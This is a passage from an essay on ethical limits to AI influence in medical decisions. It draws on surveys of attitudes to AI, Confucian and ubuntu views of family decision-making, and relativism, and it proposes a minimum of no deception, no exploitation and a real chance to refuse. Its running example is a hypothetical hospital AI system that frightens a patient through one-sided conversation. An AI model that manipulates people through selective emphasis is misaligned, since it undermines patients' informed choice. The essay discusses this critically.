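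A ban on certain means of influence, one of the five forms a limit can take, avoids most of these problems because it needs no measured threshold. A false survival figure is false however frightened the patient is, however many people use the system, and whatever the patient would otherwise have chosen. The hospital would still need a number to limit repeated pressure, such as two reminders after a refusal. Choosing two instead of three would be somewhat arbitrary, but the patient could count the reminders and complain about a third.

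## Can one limit hold where cultures disagree about autonomy?

A limit of two reminders after a refusal assumes that the decision to refuse belonged to the patient. Suppose the man with the tumour tells his doctor that he wants his wife and adult children to choose his treatment, as his own father did. The hospital's AI system can write only to him and ask only what matters to him. Many Western writers on medical ethics would approve of this, but his family may feel shut out of a decision that they and he regard as theirs.

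### Where people say they would draw the line

One way to look for a common limit is to ask people how much they would let AI do. Among the Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues, the median answer was consensual automation, which requires a person's sign-off. About 74% of answers allowed no more than that, while 16% accepted full automation. For design work and tasks such as mentoring, the median fell to decision support.

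The developers also differed a great deal from one another. The type of task and the traits the researchers measured explained about 7% of the variation in answers. Adding each developer's general readiness to accept AI raised this to 49%. Only 14.9% of those invited responded, so the survey may not represent even Microsoft's own developers, but it shows that colleagues can set quite different limits on AI.

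Public opinion can also move quickly. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. They asked about seven kinds of decision, including loans, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Across all seven, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share wanting only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Two surveys 17 months apart cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

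Countries differ too. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 2023 survey answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 45% said they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, with national figures ranging from 26% to 71%. A gap of nearly 30 points between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information and other personal traits. Willingness also varied widely within countries. The researchers' model estimated that 49% of men and 35% of women were willing, and that willingness was 24 points higher among people with high trust in online information than among those with low trust.

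*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries who should make a diagnosis.

| Preferred arrangement | All | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Together, physicians have the final say | 72.9% | 76.9% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
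| Together, with equal authority | 13.6% | 11.4% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| Together, AI has the final say | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 3.5% |

These were patients who happened to be at 74 participating hospitals, so they don't represent whole continents. Still, the same answer was the most common everywhere, by a wide margin. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a survey of heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, likewise found low support in all three countries for letting algorithms make decisions.

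The two large surveys seem to conflict, since 45% of people would let an AI doctor diagnose them but only 4% of patients preferred AI to work alone. However, the surveys used different samples and asked different questions, and people can accept an arrangement they would not choose.

A person's culture is also a poor predictor of their answer. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents rated human control as less important than the European Americans did, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but cultural group explained only about 5% of the variation in those ratings. When asked whether AI should deal with people on human terms or on its own, 52% of the Chinese respondents chose the AI's terms, compared with 20% of each American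 group. A system that assumed every Chinese user preferred the AI's terms would be wrong about nearly half of them.

None of these figures shows what is acceptable. Swiss opinion hardened in 17 months, but it would be odd to conclude that using AI for loan decisions became less morally acceptable in that time. A majority can approve of something that wrongs a minority, and people may accept a bad arrangement because they were never offered a better one. Behavior is no better a guide. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

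Surveys can still show what people expect. Most of the patients in Busch and colleagues' survey would presumably feel misled if they learned that AI had diagnosed them with no doctor involved. But none of the five possible answers mentioned the patient or the family. That makes sense for a diagnosis, which is a matter of fact, but it means the survey can't help settle who should choose the treatment.

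### Families with a say

In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), the philosopher Ruiping Fan argues that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no abstract content. He rejects the common view that they are one principle applied differently. The Western principle lets the patient decide by his own idea of a good life, while the East Asian principle gives final authority to patient and family as a single unit. The patient and family have a shared understanding of the patient's good that does not depend on his preferences.

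Medical practice in China often gives the family a large role. *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors* reports that doctors customarily inform relatives as well as the patient, even when the patient can decide, and sometimes inform the relatives first. Chinese law allows for this. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* explains that Article 1219 of the Civil Code has doctors seek consent from close relatives if the patient lacks awareness or is too psychologically fragile to be told.

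In *Which Confucianism?*, Fan (2021) says that the individual and the family both have moral authority over important personal matters, and that each holds a veto. He rejects both "parental domination" and decisions by the individual alone.

Other writers in the same tradition disagree with him. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that classical Confucian harmony means peaceful cooperation between people with different moral personalities. They don't have to agree, so a rule requiring families to agree goes against the ideal it is meant to serve. *Who defines good and bad?*, which discusses palliative care in Eastern cultures, warns that a family's collective will can absorb the patient's wishes. From Taiwan, *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy") objects to treating the matter as a choice between the patient and the family. Its author, who reviews cases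 for a hospital ethics committee, thinks family values belong in an account of autonomy but fears they can give the patriarch too much power and put harmful pressure on patients.

African philosophers have had a similar argument. Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher writing in 1984 about African thought more broadly, held that people become persons by growing into the life of a community, which takes priority over the individual. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far. He agreed that people are social by nature but said they can also examine their community's values and reject some. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, has developed ubuntu into a moral theory in which right actions promote harmony, meaning that people share a way of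 life and care about one another's welfare. In "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi criticized the revival of ubuntu, arguing that it suited small, close-knit communities that have mostly disappeared and that its promotion in South Africa was an elite project.

Western medicine has not always put the patient first either. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% of doctors in a similar survey at another American hospital preferred to tell them.

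### When the AI system addresses only the patient

The man's own request is the easy part of his case. If he has thought about it and wants his family to choose, Dworkin would count that as an exercise of autonomy, and Fan would say the family should have been involved anyway. Both could criticise a system that kept asking him for his personal preference every evening. Letting him add relatives to the conversation would be a simple improvement.

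It is harder to say what should happen if he and his family disagree. The next table compares three rules. Its veto column is an inference from Fan's description.

| He wants | His family wants | Patient decides | Each has a veto | Family decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Surgery | Monitoring | Surgery | Monitoring until they agree | Monitoring |
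| Monitoring | Surgery | Monitoring | Monitoring until they agree | Surgery |

Nobody can veto both surgery and waiting, because a man who is not having surgery is, in effect, waiting. Vetoes therefore favour whatever happens when nobody acts. In this case Fan's rule gives a different result from the individualist one only when the man wants an operation that his family opposes, and from rule by the family only when the family wants an operation that he opposes. Hospitals following Fan and hospitals following his Western opponents would often do the same thing, even if the philosophical gap between them is as wide as he says.

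A system that talks only to the man can distort the decision under any of these rules. After months of private conversation about spreading cancers, he would come to the family discussion afraid, and his relatives would not have seen what frightened him. They might give in because they love him, in which case the system would have influenced the whole family through his fear.

A shared conversation would let the family notice the slant, but a man who dreads incontinence may not say so where his daughter can read it. The hospital could ask him in private, before he uses the system, whom he wants to involve and how much he wants to know, and ask again before any operation. That would probably suit most patients, but it is not neutral, because asking him alone already treats him as the person entitled to say who decides, which is what Fan disputes.

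### Does disagreement show that morality is relative?

Moral relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some culture or group. On this view, it might be right for a doctor in one country to consult the family first and wrong for a doctor in another.

Disagreement alone does not prove relativism. Doctors argued for centuries about whether bleeding a patient cured fevers, and those who thought it did were wrong. A relativist can answer that evidence eventually settled that dispute, but no experiment will show who ought to decide about a patient's tumour. This is a better argument because it offers an explanation of why moral disagreements last. But they may last partly because people disagree about facts, such as whether bad news makes patients worse or how well relatives can predict what a patient wants. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain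 if those questions had clear answers.

Relativists also have to say whose standards count. The man may have grown up in Guangzhou and his daughter in Zurich, and the hospital may have bought its system from a company in California. If the majority view within a culture defines what is right there, Kwan and the Taiwanese critic are wrong simply because they are outnumbered. More careful relativists, such as David Wong, avoid some of these problems. Wong thinks there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and the need to cooperate rule out many moralities. Fan's own view is awkward for a relativist, because a family that claims to know what is objectively good for the patient doesn't mean that its answer is true only for families like itself.

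Universalists hold that at least some moral principles apply everywhere. They can accept a great deal of local variation in what those principles require. Take the principle that nobody should pester a person who has refused. In Iran, people following the custom of *taarof* often decline an offer politely once or twice before accepting it. If a hospital there offers a patient a visit from a nurse and he declines, a second offer may be ordinary courtesy, while in another country it could be the start of pestering. The two hospitals could follow the same principle and set different limits on the number of offers. A universal principle therefore does not entail a universal threshold, even before one considers differences in risk, vulnerability and scale. (Not every Iranian patient is being polite, of course, so it would be better to ask him whether he would like to hear about it again.)

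A universalist who believes in self-determination can say that the man exercises it by leaving the choice to his family. This works because he asked them to choose. When a man's relatives take over without asking him, Fan's two principles conflict, and a universalist has to say that one of them is mistaken.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls suggested a way to agree without settling such conflicts. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He distinguished this from a truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy, but Charles Taylor later applied the idea to agreement between cultures on human rights. For AI influence, it would mean looking for rules that Fan, Metz and a liberal individualist could all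 support, even if they never agreed on what autonomy is.

### Testing a shared minimum

One plausible limit is that an AI system must not deceive people, must not exploit their weaknesses, and must leave them a real way to refuse. A liberal can support all three requirements as protections for individual choice. In Metz's theory, deceit and exploitation are wrong because people who treat each other that way are not sharing a life or caring for one another. Fan's veto lets the patient refuse, though as a member of a family and not as the sole authority.

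Some families would object to the ban on deception. *Family roles in informed consent* describes relatives who believe that the truth would do the patient serious psychological harm and ask doctors to help in "deceiving" him. *How Does Confucianism Influence Health Behaviors, Health Outcomes and Medical Decisions?*, a scoping review, reports that withholding information is justified on the grounds that it can spare patients unnecessary suffering. Suppose the man's daughter wants the system to tell him that he has a harmless infection. The proposed minimum forbids this, and she could fairly say that it imposes a foreign idea of honesty on her family.

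The rule restricts the daughter less than it may seem to. It forbids the system to lie but does not make it volunteer the diagnosis, and it places no limit on what she tells her father. She could also ask the hospital not to give him the system. The hard case is when he asks the system directly whether he has cancer, because "please talk to your doctor" will tell him a good deal. A system could reduce the problem by asking patients in advance whether they want to hear results themselves, but someone who thinks merciful lies are right will still reject the minimum's ban on lying. Rawls sought agreement only among "reasonable" views, and calling the daughter unreasonable would be too easy a way to obtain it. It is more honest to say that the ban overrides her view, and to defend it on the ground that a patient who knows the system may lie for his own good cannot rely on its good news.

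People can also agree to a ban on exploiting weakness and mean different things by it. The system might tell the man that his children need him alive. An individualist may see this as using guilt to pressure him, while a Confucian may see it as an accurate statement of a father's duty. Agreeing on the general rule would achieve little unless people also agreed on examples. Both sides could probably agree that the system must not time such a message for the hour when he is most frightened, or send it because his clinic earns more from surgery. Local rules might have to decide whether the message itself is acceptable.

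Individualists will mostly complain that the minimum is too weak. In the original example, the system told the man nothing false and let him stop at any time, and he had no obvious weakness to exploit until it had made him afraid. If deception means only false statements, the minimum would allow months of one-sided conversation. The ban on deception therefore has to cover false impressions created by leaving things out, such as the belief that tumours like his usually spread. Advocates of family decision-making also have reason to want this wider ban, since relatives who rely on what he tells them will pick up the same false impression. Even the wider ban would not stop a scrupulously accurate system from weakening his habit of thinking for himself.

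A real way to refuse is the part most likely to exist in policy but not in practice. A woman who has always gone along with her husband may never press a button marked "I disagree", particularly if he is holding the phone. At the least, she must be able to refuse in private and without losing any care. A hospital could check this by asking some patients alone, and others with relatives present, whether they want to keep using the system. If 30 in 100 declined when alone but only 5 in 100 declined with relatives present, an individualist would conclude that families were silencing about 25 people in every 100. Fan could reply that patients think more carefully with their families beside them. To find out who was right, the hospital would have to ask the patients later whether they stood by their answers. It would also have to decide whether to ask them alone, since the presence of relatives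 could affect this answer too.
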